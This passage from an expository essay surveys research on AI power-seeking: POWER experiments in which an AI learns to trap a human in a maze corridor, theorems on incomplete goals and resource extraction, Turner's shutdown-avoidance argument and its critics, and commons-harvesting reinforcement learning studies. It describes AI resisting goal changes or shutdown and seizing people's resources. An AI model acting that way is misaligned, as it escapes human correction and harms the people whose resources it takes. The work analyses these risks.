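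This figure depends on how they produced the goals in between. For a goal correlation of 0.2, they gave the AI exactly the human's goal with probability 0.2 and an independent goal with probability 0.8. As a result, each state's POWER at any goal correlation β is a weighted average of its values in the two extreme cases:

$$\text{POWER}_{\beta}(s)=\beta\,\text{POWER}_{1}(s)+(1-\beta)\,\text{POWER}_{0}(s)$$

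Each AI in this experiment is either perfectly aligned with the human or has unrelated goals. At the neutral point, one AI in five is aligned, and on average that good case offsets the four bad ones. A human who gets one of those four is no better off than before.

Developers who try to align an AI and partly fail would probably get a different kind of mismatch, such as an AI that shares most of the human's preferences but gets some of them wrong. Harris and Suo say that the shape of their curve depends strongly on how the goals are mixed, and that correlation is not a usable measure of alignment outside examples like theirs. The AI's highest rewards might fall where the human's are lowest. Suppose the human's rewards are spread evenly from 0 to 1 over 81 states, and the AI's rewards are the same except that it gives the human's worst state a reward of 1. The two goals have a correlation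 of about 0.93, yet the AI gets as much reward in the human's worst state as in the human's best. If that one reward were slightly higher, the AI would head for the worst state whenever it could reach it. The threshold of 0.2 therefore applies to one grid and one way of drawing goals, and is little evidence of how closely a real AI's goals must match people's.

### A maze, with and without contact

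In a second set of experiments, Harris and Suo used a maze with 31 open cells, which gives 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. All the goals were independent. They compared agents with a discount factor of 0.1, for whom the next step makes up 90% of POWER, with agents at 0.99, for whom it makes up only 1%. They also added a rule that the two agents may not occupy the same cell. An agent standing in a corridor or at a junction now blocks the way. The rule removes the 31 states in which the agents would overlap and leaves 930. The POWER correlations were:

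| Agents | Overlap allowed | Overlap forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Contact made the short-sighted agents less opposed and the far-sighted agents more opposed.

Two states help explain the short-sighted result. The human is in the same cell in both, but the AI is in the corridor right beside the human in the first state and at a junction, where it has more moves, in the second. When the agents can overlap, the human's POWER is 0.680 in the first state and 0.653 in the second, so the human is better off when the AI has fewer options. When they can't overlap, the AI in the first state blocks one of the human's moves. The human's POWER there drops to 0.640, while in the second state it barely changes, at 0.651, so the human is now better off when the AI has more options.

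Both agents have lower POWER when they are adjacent, because they are in each other's way. This gives them a common interest in keeping apart, which raises the correlation slightly towards zero. Harris and Suo say that the agents "collaborate" to avoid each other, but they base this on the lower POWER in adjacent states and do not report how often the agents kept apart.

When the agents are far-sighted, the rule gives the AI an opportunity to trap the human. The maze has a dead-end corridor in its upper right, and an AI standing at the entrance can keep the human inside. In the states that show this most clearly, the human is in one of two cells in the corridor and the AI is two steps from being able to block it. The AI's POWER is at its highest in these states, while the human's is much lower than elsewhere. This small cluster of states helps lower the correlation from −0.32 to −0.45.

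Trapping the human helps the AI even though its goal is unrelated to the human's. Harris and Suo don't isolate the reason, but it may be that the AI's reward depends on where both agents stand. An AI that controls when the human can leave the corridor therefore controls more of what determines its reward. If its reward depended only on its own position, it would have less reason to guard the exit, although it might still benefit from keeping the human out of its way.

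A commenter asked Harris about negotiators who gain by giving up options. In the commenter's example, a car buyer publicly commits to paying no more than 5,000 dollars, and the seller, who would settle for that, has to accept. Harris replied that corridor blocking is a similar case, since the AI must stay at the mouth of the corridor to keep the human in. In the maze, the AI's POWER was higher when it could still choose whether to block than when it was blocking. Across its many possible goals, the AI valued being able to trap the human but preferred to keep its own freedom of movement.

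The blocking option appeared fairly abruptly as Harris and Suo raised the discount factor, somewhere above 0.9. Below that, being near the corridor did not visibly increase the AI's POWER. They had not expected such a sharp change and suggest studying how common it is. If the pattern held more widely, tests on short-sighted agents could miss a conflict that appears once the same agents plan further ahead. The result comes from one corridor in one maze, which is too little evidence to tell how often that would happen.

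In this maze, longer planning made the conflict worse only when one agent could confine the other. Without contact, the far-sighted pair had the weaker negative correlation, −0.32 against −0.54. With contact, the two pairs had equal correlations to two decimal places. The table therefore does not support the idea that far-sighted agents are always more opposed. The effect is more limited than Harris's early hint about crowded central cells would suggest, or than Turner and colleagues conjectured about far-sighted agents taking resources from everyone else.

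### What the human loses

None of these worlds is zero-sum. If the two agents' rewards added up to the same total in every joint state, their POWERs would too, because each is a weighted average of future rewards under the same pair of policies. Every state that was better for the AI would be worse for the human by the same amount, and the correlation would be −1. The measured correlations are between −0.32 and −0.54. A correlation also doesn't measure how much each agent gains or loses. In the one-step example, going from one place to two gave the AI 0.167 more and the human 0.05 less.

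The correlations also don't show whether the human ends up worse off than before. That would require a baseline, and Harris and Suo report none. The easiest one to use would have been the random AI from the first stage of training. They could have taken what the human's frozen policy earned beside the random AI and subtracted what it earned beside the trained one. They do map the POWER of a lone agent in the same maze, but these values can't serve directly as a baseline without AI, because the lone agent's rewards belong to 31 cells, while the human's belong to 961 pairs of positions.

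The correlation also counts every state equally, so conflict in states the two agents would almost never reach lowers α as much as conflict in states they visit often. In the same reply that discusses the car buyer, Harris suggested plotting an agent's POWER along the path it takes. He expected it to rise at first, as the agent moves to positions that suit many goals, and then to fall as the agent commits to its own goal. Plotting the human's POWER along the same path would come closer to showing how much the human loses when the AI succeeds.

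These experiments describe an extreme case in which the AI has complete knowledge of the human and the human never notices the AI. This may be a reasonable model of people's first encounter with something much faster than they are, but it leaves out most of what people would do if they lived beside AI for years, such as staying out of the corridor or walling it off. If the human relearned while the AI's policy stayed fixed, the human could not do worse, because keeping the old habits would remain possible. If the AI then adapted in turn, either side might gain or lose, and the definition of POWER would again run into the problem of multiple equilibria.

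Two other choices could affect the results. The AI's behaviour during the human's training had a fairly strong effect in early tests. When the AI followed a fixed routine instead of moving at random, the human usually became easier for the trained AI to exploit. Harris and Suo didn't publish those data. They also drew all rewards uniformly between 0 and 1, although they think real-world rewards are sparser, with a few outcomes worth far more than the rest. Two agents with sparse, unrelated goals might rarely value the same states, or they might both place a very high value on the few positions from which they can reach anything valuable.

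Harris and Suo ran hundreds of experiments but describe only a handful, and they call their conclusions anecdotal rather than systematic. They think misalignment by default is fairly robust, but say they could be wrong and that this would be good news. They would most like to find environments where misalignment doesn't occur, because these might show how to prevent it. The argument from separate rewards gives one example. If neither agent cares about the other's position or can obstruct it, the correlation is zero.

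### Later work

In October 2022, Gladstone AI released the code as POWERplay, a free Python toolkit. It estimates POWER for one or two agents and includes commands that reproduce every figure from the original experiments. The developers hoped that a capable graduate student could repeat the experiments within an hour and have new results within a week. But as of late 2026, there seems to be no independent replication of the maze results and no systematic test of which environments produce a negative correlation. Later researchers have mostly built different measures instead of rerunning these experiments.

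Some of these measures include the baseline that Harris and Suo left out. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) studies an AI that can act only by advising a person. Its baseline is what would happen without an adviser, described by how much time the process spends in each state and what the person does there, with later times counting for less. The AI's power is the largest shift from this baseline that its advice could cause. A large shift may be good or bad for the person, so this measures influence, not harm. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures how much a bystander loses compared with a baseline in which the assistant acts randomly.

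Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use the same kind of multi-agent model as Harris and Suo, but score a person's power by how likely the person would be to reach each of a range of goals if they tried. This score leaves out the AI's goals and measures only what the person can still achieve. It would count the human's being trapped in the corridor as a loss whether or not the AI gained anything, which a correlation between two agents' POWERs can't do by itself.

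Every measure that averages over goals has a more basic limit. Tarsney argues that we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give without knowing what the agent ultimately wants. An AI that only wants to sit in the lower left of the maze has no use for the corridor in the upper right, however valuable that corridor is on average.

Nothing in these grids runs out, either. A reward stays in place after an agent collects it, and one agent can deny the other only room to move. An AI whose goal consumes something people also need can harm them without trapping them, even if its goal doesn't depend on where they are.

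## An AI that spends a shared budget on its own goal

Suppose people want two things, a and b, and have ten units of a resource to divide between the two. Their utility is ln a + ln b, so each additional unit of either adds less utility than the last. An AI controls the division and tries only to make a as large as possible. At the start, two units go to a and eight to b.

| Units in a | Units in b | People's utility |
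|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

People had too little of a at the start, so the first three units the AI moves help them, but every unit after that hurts them. Beyond a = 8 they are worse off than if the AI had done nothing, and as b approaches zero their utility falls without limit. The AI's goal is the same throughout, and it is something people want too. Whether the AI's gains hurt people depends on how much of the budget it has already moved. An AI that was satisfied with a = 6 would leave people with a utility of 3.18, so it also matters whether the goal can be satisfied, as it does in bargaining.

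### When an incomplete goal must do harm

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when this kind of harm is unavoidable. In their model, a person's utility U rises with each of L attributes of the world. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once the world is at the limit, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall. The person can change the world only by giving an AI a goal, and that goal covers only some of the attributes. The AI then changes the world gradually, by any route, until it can't improve any further on that goal.

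If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the AI's goal ends up at its floor. Otherwise the AI could still take a little more from that attribute and spend it on one it was told about. This may be harmless if the floor is comfortable. To find out when it is a disaster, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell pick a level of utility u and consider all the states that are both possible and worth at least u to the person:

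$$A_u=\{\,s : C(s)\le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s)\ge u\,\}$$

Suppose that, for every u, the set of possible states that give the person utility of at least u is compact, which here means that no attribute can rise or fall without limit within it. Then, whichever attributes the goal leaves out and however low we set u, the person is guaranteed to end up with u or less if the minimum possible value of just one omitted attribute is low enough.

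The proof starts from the fact that a compact set of acceptable states includes one that is best for the AI's goal. From there, if the floor is low enough, the AI can take a bit more from the omitted attribute and score higher than any acceptable state allows. The AI eventually exceeds that score, so it must leave the acceptable states. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some u, an AI could pursue at least one incomplete goal to the limit while the person's utility keeps returning to u or higher.

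The example with a and b meets the condition if we measure the two goods by their logarithms. Neither logarithm can exceed ln 10, so if their sum is at least u, neither can be below u − ln 10. How badly people fare then depends on the floor for b. If b cannot fall below one unit, people end up with 2.20. With a floor of two units they end up exactly where they started, and with a floor of three they gain, ending up with 3.04.

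The condition fails if the two goods are interchangeable. People who value a + b don't care how the AI divides the ten units, and people who value 2a + b gain from every unit it moves. Harm requires something like diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell express this through an attribute's sensitivity, the utility that a little more of it adds per unit of budget:

$$\text{sensitivity}_i=\frac{\partial U/\partial s_i}{\partial C/\partial s_i}$$

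The set is provably compact if each sensitivity falls towards zero as its attribute grows, provided that the attributes contribute separately to utility and to the constraint, and that each extra unit of any attribute always uses more than a negligible amount of the budget.

The paper's example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about the sum of four things: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, a limit that represents limited attention and screen space. The recommender pursues only revenue and engagement quality. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. The same happens if the recommender pursues any other pair.

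With invented starting values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, utility would begin at 16, peak at 20 when all four equal 5, and end at about 14.1 if nothing can fall below zero. The overall loss is limited. Unlimited losses require something that can keep getting worse for a very long time, so the theorem is most worrying for the things whose loss would harm people most.

### Two ways to keep the gains

One remedy is an AI that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. The person gives it their own utility function with those attributes frozen at today's values, so any progress it makes toward its goal also benefits the person. But this can leave the AI little to do. In the example, all ten units are in use, so an AI that must leave b unchanged can't increase a either. If a and b had used only two and four units, it could have spent the spare four on a and raised utility from 2.08 to 3.18. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell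 also warn that it is hard to make an AI leave a large and unknown set of things unchanged, which is the problem that impact measures try to solve.

The other remedy is for the person to check the state of the world at regular intervals and either give the AI a new goal or switch it off. Without further assumptions, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately, because it might destroy a huge amount of b for a tiny gain in a. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the AI is efficient, meaning that it reduces attributes omitted from its goal only to increase those included.

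The person should then name the attributes with the highest sensitivities at that moment. When a is 2 and b is 8, the sensitivities are 1/2 and 1/8, so "increase a" is the right instruction. At five units each, both sensitivities are 1/5, and the person should stop the AI. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that near the current state, any efficient progress on a goal chosen this way raises the person's utility. The AI must move slowly enough for the person to stop it in time. If it moves one unit between checks, the person can stop it at a = 5, but if it moves seven, a reaches 9 before the next check and utility falls to 2.20, lower than at the start.

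Neither remedy alone necessarily brings the world to the state the person likes best, but the two together make it converge there. At each check, the person names only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the AI leaves all the others unchanged.

All of this requires the person to notice what is happening and still be able to change the AI's goal. In the model, the AI accepts each new goal. An AI that really wanted as much of a as possible would have a reason to resist, because a person who stopped it at five units would keep it from getting the other five.

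### Taking from places the AI doesn't care about

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's AI wants at least something that people want. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) consider an agent that may not care about people at all. They divide the universe into regions, and the agent's utility is the sum of the values it assigns to each region's final state. The AI's utility had the same form in Turner's universe with two sealed halves, where the people's half didn't affect the AI's decisions. But Benson-Tilsen and Soares's agent can move resources from one region to another.

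Say that people live in region h, and that the agent is indifferent to it, meaning that every state of h is worth the same to the agent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan that produces new resources in a region and pays back whatever it uses. Building solar panels takes energy, for example, but the panels return it. They prove three theorems:

- If an optimal plan leaves enough resources idle to start a cheap lunch in h, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from h.
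- If those resources would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan takes resources from h.
- The same holds for an agent that cares about h a little. Let Δ be the largest difference that the state of h can make to its utility, u the best it can do elsewhere without resources from h, and v what it can do elsewhere with them. If v > u + Δ, every optimal plan takes resources from h.

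An agent may therefore leave people alone if taking their resources uses up more than it yields, if the resources are no use to it elsewhere, or if it cares enough about what happens to the people. The theorems guarantee only that at least one action extracts something from h, which could be a single solar panel on an empty roof.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy world called the Bit Universe to show how much an agent can take from people. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which yields one unit of energy and permanently destroys the bit, or use one unit to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible, and some regions count for more than others. Suppose people like the pattern 0101 in region h, the agent is indifferent to h, and there are four 0s elsewhere. The agent burns all four of the people's bits and uses the energy to turn the four 0s into 1s.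 If every bit elsewhere were already a 1, the agent would have no use for the energy, and so no reason to burn the pattern.

An agent can care about region h and still destroy the pattern there. If it also wants 1s in h, it will turn the 0s there into 1s or burn them, leaving at most one 0. People are safe only if the agent's preferences about their region are close enough to their own.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that a powerful AI could take energy from space and from the Earth as well. They are replying to writers who claim that space is so rich in resources that such an AI would leave people alone. Each square metre of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day, and the plants and other living matter on it hold around a hundred million. To show that an indifferent AI would ignore people, one would have to show that collecting this energy would take more resources than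 the energy is worth to the AI.

This is a good reply for an agent that can act in every region at once, as theirs can. A real AI with a limited number of machines might use them all in richer regions for a long time. The theorems allow for this, since a cheap lunch counts only if it can start with resources that the best plan leaves idle.

People in region h take no actions in this model. Any resistance they would put up, or anything they could offer, is represented only in the resources the agent expects each of its actions to use and produce. Benson-Tilsen and Soares conclude that such an agent would trade with people for as long as trade brings in more resources than force. They also note that their agent plans perfectly, and that a limited AI might never find the same plans.

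### How many goals lead to seeking power?

The researchers who built these models chose the agents' goals. Turner and colleagues asked what an agent alone in its world would do under most goals. If an agent can either be off forever or stay on and settle into one of two other states, there are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to the three states. Being off is best in two of them, and staying on is best in the other four.

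The general theorem uses the same kind of count. A larger set of options contains a copy of a smaller one if relabelling some states turns the smaller set into part of the larger. When it does, at least as many rearrangements of any given rewards favour the larger set as favour the smaller. The theorem applies only to environments with the right symmetries, but many have them.

An agent that maximises its average reward over the long run does better under most goals by avoiding shutdown, provided that shutdown is a single state it can't leave and there are several other states where it could settle. In the video game Pac-Man, running into a ghost leads to one final screen, while surviving keeps thousands of outcomes open. Surviving is therefore better under most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score.

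The theorem's link to POWER is looser than the paper's title suggests. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which seeking POWER is suboptimal for most goals. This can happen because POWER averages how much an agent could get across goals, while the theorem counts how many goals favour each option.

The theorem doesn't include other agents. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) gives an informal argument for adding them. An agent with a million dollars and two years can reach far more final states than one with a thousand dollars and two months. By the same logic, most goals should favour acquiring nearly all available resources. These are finite, and people want them for other things, so Turner speculates that optimal agents tend to come into conflict with people. Like the original paper, he acknowledges that this last step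 still lacks a formal explanation.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares fill part of this gap by proving that an agent with a general use for resources will take them from people when it gains more than it uses up in taking them. But their proof assumes the agent's goal is given, and they don't count how many goals meet its conditions.

### Does the theorem apply to real AIs?

In his thesis, Turner answers the objection that real AIs are never optimal by extending the theorem to "retargetable" decision procedures, roughly those that can be redirected from one option to another by changing their parameters. His example is a choice between one card in box A and two cards in box B. An agent that picks a card at random takes one from B two times in three, though it isn't optimising anything. The extended theorem doesn't cover an agent that always takes the card in A, whatever its parameters.

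Turner later raised a more serious problem, which is that rewards don't necessarily become an AI's goal. In his essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he explains that rewarding a robot for picking up trash strengthens its routines for recognising and collecting trash, which is different from giving it the goal of having as much trash put away as possible. In a footnote to a later version of the power-seeking paper, Turner and colleagues say they assume that reward functions describe a trained agent's goals reasonably well. They think this assumption is roughly true for a chess program rewarded only for winning, but untrue in some other cases.

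We therefore can't learn much about which goals training will produce by counting reward functions. The same doubt applies to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results. If an AI doesn't maximise the goal it was given, the harm they warn of is no longer certain, but their remedies are also weaker, because a person can't rely on redirecting the AI by giving it a new goal.

Tarsney proves his point about ranking options by power with an example in which two agents choose differently between the same two kinds of control, so no measure of power can predict both choices. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. A veto lets an agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that hates one outcome and likes the other three equally does better with the veto, which guarantees it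 a good outcome, than with the boost, which gives it one with probability 5/6. An agent that likes only one outcome does better with the boost, which gives that outcome a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3.

Tarsney still defends a weaker version of the claim. If one option lets an agent do everything another option allows and more, an agent with a randomly chosen goal is more likely to take it. Having extra money, energy or computing power nearly meets this condition. He adds that the exact probability hardly matters for the risk, since even a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power is more than enough reason to worry.

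Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that the theorem supports this worry. More money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To show that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, one would have to show that AIs will want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would permanently disempower humanity to get it. Avoiding shutdown is a much weaker tendency, since an agent might want to stay on to help people or save whales.

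Thorstad also objects to how the theorem counts states. In one thought experiment, the single off state is replaced with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If we accept this, we can easily fix the danger by adding a Dreamland. If we reply that a clever agent would see all these states as much the same, then we can't draw conclusions from the fact that shutdown is just one state. The count depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, which seems to be a real weakness of the theorem as evidence about AI.

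Thorstad's last objection is that an agent acts on the values it has, not on rearrangements of them. Somebody who helps an old lady across the street could have had values that favour robbing her, but a decent upbringing makes this unlikely, and good training might do the same for an AI. Turner partly anticipates this objection. He grants that designers usually try to specify good goals, and he generalises his results to cases where only some goals are plausible. The conclusion then depends on which goals training tends to produce, and Thorstad thinks the argument should have addressed that from the start.

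To support the claim that AIs do learn decent values, Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. The model refused to consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that it understood the problem with the plan, but Turner's thesis points out that an AI may know what people want and still not do it.

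### How much would an AI have to care?

Thorstad's bank example fits Benson-Tilsen and Soares's third theorem quite well. For someone with strong enough scruples, Δ is at least as large as the gain from robbery. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how much weight an AI would give to what people need.

The ten-unit example shows how much might be enough. If the AI maximises ln a + w ln b, where w is the weight it gives to b, it leaves 10w/(1 + w) units in b.

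| Weight on b | Units left in b | People's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | approaches 0 | falls without limit |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 2.11 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 1 | 5 | 3.22 |

An AI that gives b a quarter of the weight people do leaves them as well off as they were at the start, and any weight between that and full agreement leaves them better off. Even a very small weight limits how much they can lose. This is encouraging, but it holds only if the AI gets diminishing returns from a, as people do, and its goal includes everything that matters to them. If people also needed a third good drawn from the same budget, and the AI gave that good no weight, it would leave nothing for it, however much weight it gave b.

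The total in this example stays at ten units whatever the AI does. But many shared resources, such as fisheries and pastures, shrink when someone takes too much and grow back when left alone, so even a selfish agent can have a reason to take less.

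## Learning agents that harvest a common resource

Suppose a fishing ground holds 100 units of fish. An agent can take the 10 units that grow back each season and go on doing so for ever, or it can take all 100 now and leave nothing to breed. If the first catch comes now and the agent's discount factor is γ, the seasonal catch is worth

$$10+10\gamma+10\gamma^{2}+\dots=\frac{10}{1-\gamma}$$

At γ = 0.99 this comes to 1,000, so a far-sighted agent with no competitors leaves the stock alone. At γ = 0.8 it is only 50, so the agent does better by taking everything. The two options are worth the same at γ = 0.9.

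If two agents share the ground, their payoffs are:

| What the agents do | At γ = 0.99 | At γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Both leave the stock and split the yield | 500 each | 25 each |
| Both take as much as they can now | 50 each | 50 each |
| One takes everything now | 100 and 0 | 100 and 0 |

Impatient agents are again dividing a fixed budget of 100 units, and neither has any reason to wait. Patient agents can gain a lot by waiting, and neither would take all the fish if it expected the other to hold back. But an agent that expects the other to grab the fish does better by grabbing too, since it then gets 50 units instead of nothing. For patient agents, mutual restraint and mutual grabbing are therefore both Nash equilibria.

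A little distrust is enough to make a patient agent stop holding back. Even if the agent got the whole yield, a 10% chance each season that another agent would clear the ground would cut the value of waiting from 1,000 to about 92, which is less than the 100 it could take now. Crowding has a similar effect, because with more than ten patient agents, each one's share of the yield is worth less than 100.

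Since 2017, researchers have trained programs in small simulated worlds with shared resources and measured how much they fight or overharvest. The programs fought or overharvested less when food was plentiful, when few of them shared a stock, or when their rewards overlapped. They hunted together when joint work brought larger rewards, and they traded when they had different skills and tastes and a safe way to swap goods. In most of these experiments, the programs were about equal in ability and no humans took part.

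### Gathering and Wolfpack

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) built two games for pairs of agents. Each agent sees part of a grid and learns by trial and error with its own neural network, treating the other agent as part of the environment.

In Gathering, the agents collect apples worth 1 each, and a collected apple reappears after a fixed delay. Each agent can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the other agent from the game for a set time. Firing earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition while the other agent is gone.

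Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to reappear and how long a hit kept the rival out. Agents fired more often when either delay was longer. When apples came back faster than one agent could pick them, even far-sighted agents did not learn to attack.

To find out what kind of game this was, Leibo and colleagues matched peaceful agents from the rich worlds and aggressive agents from the poor ones against each other. Where the payoffs formed a social dilemma, it was usually a prisoner's dilemma in which attacking was defection, so the agents had a common interest in peace even in these hostile worlds. Two aggressive agents each get some time alone with the apples because they take turns knocking each other out, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never gets any.

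Far-sighted agents fired more than short-sighted ones, the opposite of what the fishing example would suggest. The difference is probably that apples in Gathering reappear however greedily the agents pick, so a patient agent has no stock to protect. Firing takes time now and benefits the agent later, once the rival is gone. Patience therefore makes firing more attractive, much as it made trapping a human in a corridor more attractive to the AI in Harris and Suo's maze.

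In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a third player, the prey. When one wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are within it. The wolves hunted together more often as the bonus for a joint capture rose and as the radius grew. Sometimes they met first and hunted as a pair, and sometimes one found the prey and waited for the other.

Leibo and colleagues also compared smaller and larger neural networks, treating size as a rough stand-in for cognitive capacity. Agents with larger networks were more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Their explanation is that larger networks are better at learning whichever behaviour takes more skill. In Gathering, hitting a moving rival is harder than picking apples, which an agent can do while almost ignoring its rival. A wolf in Wolfpack can hunt alone without watching its partner,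 so timing a joint capture is the harder skill. On this account, whether more capable agents are more hostile or more cooperative depends on which behaviour takes more skill in that environment. The evidence comes from only two games, but it is a good reason not to assume that smarter agents will always find the cooperative outcome.

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (2026) describes a similar split among language-model agents competing for a limited resource. Individual learning increased overload when the resource was scarce but helped bring overload close to zero when the resource was plentiful.

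### A stock that can run out

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, changed the rule for apples so that greed could destroy the supply. An apple now grows back only if there are other apples within two squares of it:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never regrows |
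| 1 or 2 | 1% | 100 steps |
| 3 or 4 | 5% | 20 steps |
| 5 or more | 10% | 10 steps |

These waiting times assume that the neighbouring apples stay as they are. If agents take every apple in an area, none grow back there until the game resets after about 1,000 steps. Agents can again fire a beam, and a single hit removes an agent for 25 steps.

An agent that was alone on a small map learned to harvest sustainably. To see what happened in groups, Perolat and colleagues used four measures:

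- Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group collects per step.
- Equality is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. It is 1 if everyone collects the same amount, and 1/12 if one agent out of twelve collects everything.
- Sustainability is the average time at which agents collect their apples. It is low if they eat everything early.
- Peace is the average number of agents in play rather than in time-out.

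If R<sub>i</sub> is the number of apples that agent i collects and N is the number of agents, the formula for equality is

$$E=1-\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lvert R_i-R_j\rvert}{2N\sum_i R_i}$$

Learning went through three phases. For roughly the first 900 games, the agents wandered around, found apples by chance and learned not to use the beam. Apples stayed plentiful. Then the agents became good at finding apples, and the stock collapsed. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples per game as when they had acted at random, and the map was bare about halfway through each game. From around game 1,500, they learned to tag each other, at first only when apples were very scarce and later also when they were plentiful. Efficiency and sustainability rose to slightly above their original levels, while peace kept falling.

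The agents' new skill cut the group's harvest to less than half of what random behaviour had produced. This conflict was far from zero-sum, because nobody got the missing apples.

Perolat and colleagues attribute the recovery to agents being knocked out of the game, which left fewer of them harvesting at any time. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) instead describes agents in this phase as balancing immediate reward against preserving the commons, which sounds like restraint. Perolat and colleagues have the better evidence, because when they disabled the beam, the agents still frequently ran out of apples before the end. *Gossip Agents* (2026) reports the same three phases in Harvest, a similar game, and also concludes that the agents saved the stock by excluding rivals.

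### Who gains from exclusion

In the experiment that most resembles people living beside a stronger AI, only one of twelve agents could use the beam. That agent took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested there sustainably. It collected more apples than the others, which mostly stripped the rest of the map.

But the twelfth agent did not necessarily make the eleven weaker agents worse off. Perolat and colleagues also tested groups with different proportions of agents that tag and agents that don't. Late in training, an agent earned more by tagging whatever the others did, so the equilibrium was for everyone to tag. The group did best when seven agents did not tag. When more than five agents were not tagging, replacing one of them with a tagger raised the earnings of the other non-taggers, presumably because the apples were then harvested less heavily.

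The baseline in this comparison is an extra agent that harvests as carelessly as the rest. The weaker agents might have done better still with no extra agent.

Exclusion also made the agents less equal. On maps divided into walled regions with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to guard an entrance could take most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally rich, but never did if the first agent held a region where apples grew faster. Where regions had several entrances or no walls, learning first gave no lasting advantage.

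### Saving the stock without a fight

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, asked how much agents would have to care about each other to sustain such a stock. Their version, Commons Harvest, has six patches of apples and up to seven agents, which they added one at a time. All five training runs kept up a good harvest with two to four agents, but the harvest collapsed with five to seven. An agent gets the full value of each apple it picks, while everyone shares the loss from slower regrowth, so each agent's part of that loss shrinks as the group grows.

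Willis and colleagues then had the agents exchange part of their rewards. Each of n agents keeps a share s of its own reward R<sub>i</sub> and divides the rest equally among the others, so it ends up with

$$R'_i=s\,R_i+\frac{1-s}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

At s = 1 every agent is selfish, and at s = 1/n everyone receives the same. Starting with seven agents that had already learned to strip the patches, Willis and colleagues lowered s in steps:

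| Share each agent keeps | Weight on another's apple compared with its own | Average group harvest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 1/5 | 208 |
| 0.33 | 1/3 | 295 |
| 0.29 | 2/5 | 540 |
| 0.25 | 1/2 | 510 |

The agents needed more than a little concern for others, though not as much as they had for themselves. In the ten-unit budget, by contrast, giving even slight weight to people's other needs limited the damage an AI could do. In Commons Harvest, a stock that falls to zero stays there, so agents that are only somewhat too greedy can still lose most of it.

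The threshold is specific to this game and to agents that had already learned to be selfish. When Willis and colleagues started with agents that had only played alone, a slightly larger s also led to cooperation, though more slowly. The agents also had trouble coordinating. Even with shared rewards, seven agents together harvested less than one could alone, so they would all have been better off if six had stayed out of the way while the seventh harvested.

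More recent experiments have looked for other ways to protect the stock:

- *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) gives agents a concern for others' rewards and for fairness. They kept the apples growing, while agents trained with two other methods left the map almost bare. Equality was high under all three methods, so the agents that failed ended up about equally poor.
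- *In Trust We Survive* (2026) rewards each agent only for what it collects, but uses a learning rule based on trust. Over 30 runs, these agents clashed less and left more of the resource behind than agents without the rule.
- *An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (2026) varies how fast the environment responds to what agents do. In one of its games, a fast response used up the resource before cooperation could spread. At the slowest setting, cooperation had time to grow first.

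The second of these results matters most for whether selfish agents must ruin each other, because the agents' rewards stayed the same and only the way they learned changed.

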